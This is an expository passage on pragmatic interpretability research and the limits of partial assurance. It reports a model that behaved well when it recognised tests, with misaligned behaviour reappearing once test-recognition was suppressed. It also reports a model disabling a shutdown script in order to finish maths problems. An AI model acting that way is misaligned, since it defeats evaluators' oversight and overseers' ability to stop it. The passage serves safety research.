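Many purposes don't require a comprehensive explanation. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. The team now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and judges a method by whether it helps with a concrete task. It starts with the simplest methods, such as reading the model's written reasoning, and turns to more complicated ones only when those fail.

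The main example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour, and the rate fell unexpectedly to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on two prompts to find a direction associated with recognising a test, then subtracted that direction while the model worked. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers didn't know in detail how the model recognised tests, and this simple method worked at least as well as sparse autoencoders. The paper concludes that partial understanding was sufficient.

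In another case, the DeepMind team needed no access to the model's internal activity. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a series of maths problems. This looked like an attempt to avoid being switched off. The model's written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it, so the team stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else. The model then always complied.

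Both explanations answered a specific question, and an experiment could test each one, but neither could show what else the models might do. In Anthropic's case, the correction was partial, so the true rate of misaligned behaviour may have been higher than 8%. The team does not rule out that more ambitious work could succeed with enough time, and it describes reverse-engineering as one bet among several.

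The pragmatic approach gives up the assurance that nothing important was missed. Sharkey and colleagues write that mechanistic interpretability could eventually provide greater assurance about AI systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes that better interpretability will let people set bounds on the errors a system could make, which would matter in fields where even a few mistakes do great harm. A method that finds only some problems cannot set such bounds. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

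An invented example shows how little a clean result may tell an inspector. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and an inspection would find it 25% of the time without ever raising a false alarm. If the inspection finds nothing, the chance that the mechanism is there falls only to

(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 7.7%

With an inspection that finds 99% of such mechanisms, it would fall to about 0.1%. Lindsey and colleagues likewise write that if their own method found no problem in a model, this would be only modest evidence that the model was safe, because there is a significant chance that the method would miss a problem that was there.

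In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda recommends a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence. In the example, five independent inspections that each find the mechanism 25% of the time would lower the chance that it is present from 10% to about 2.6% if they all found nothing. But if all five overlook the same rare features, four of them add no information, and the chance falls only to 7.7%.
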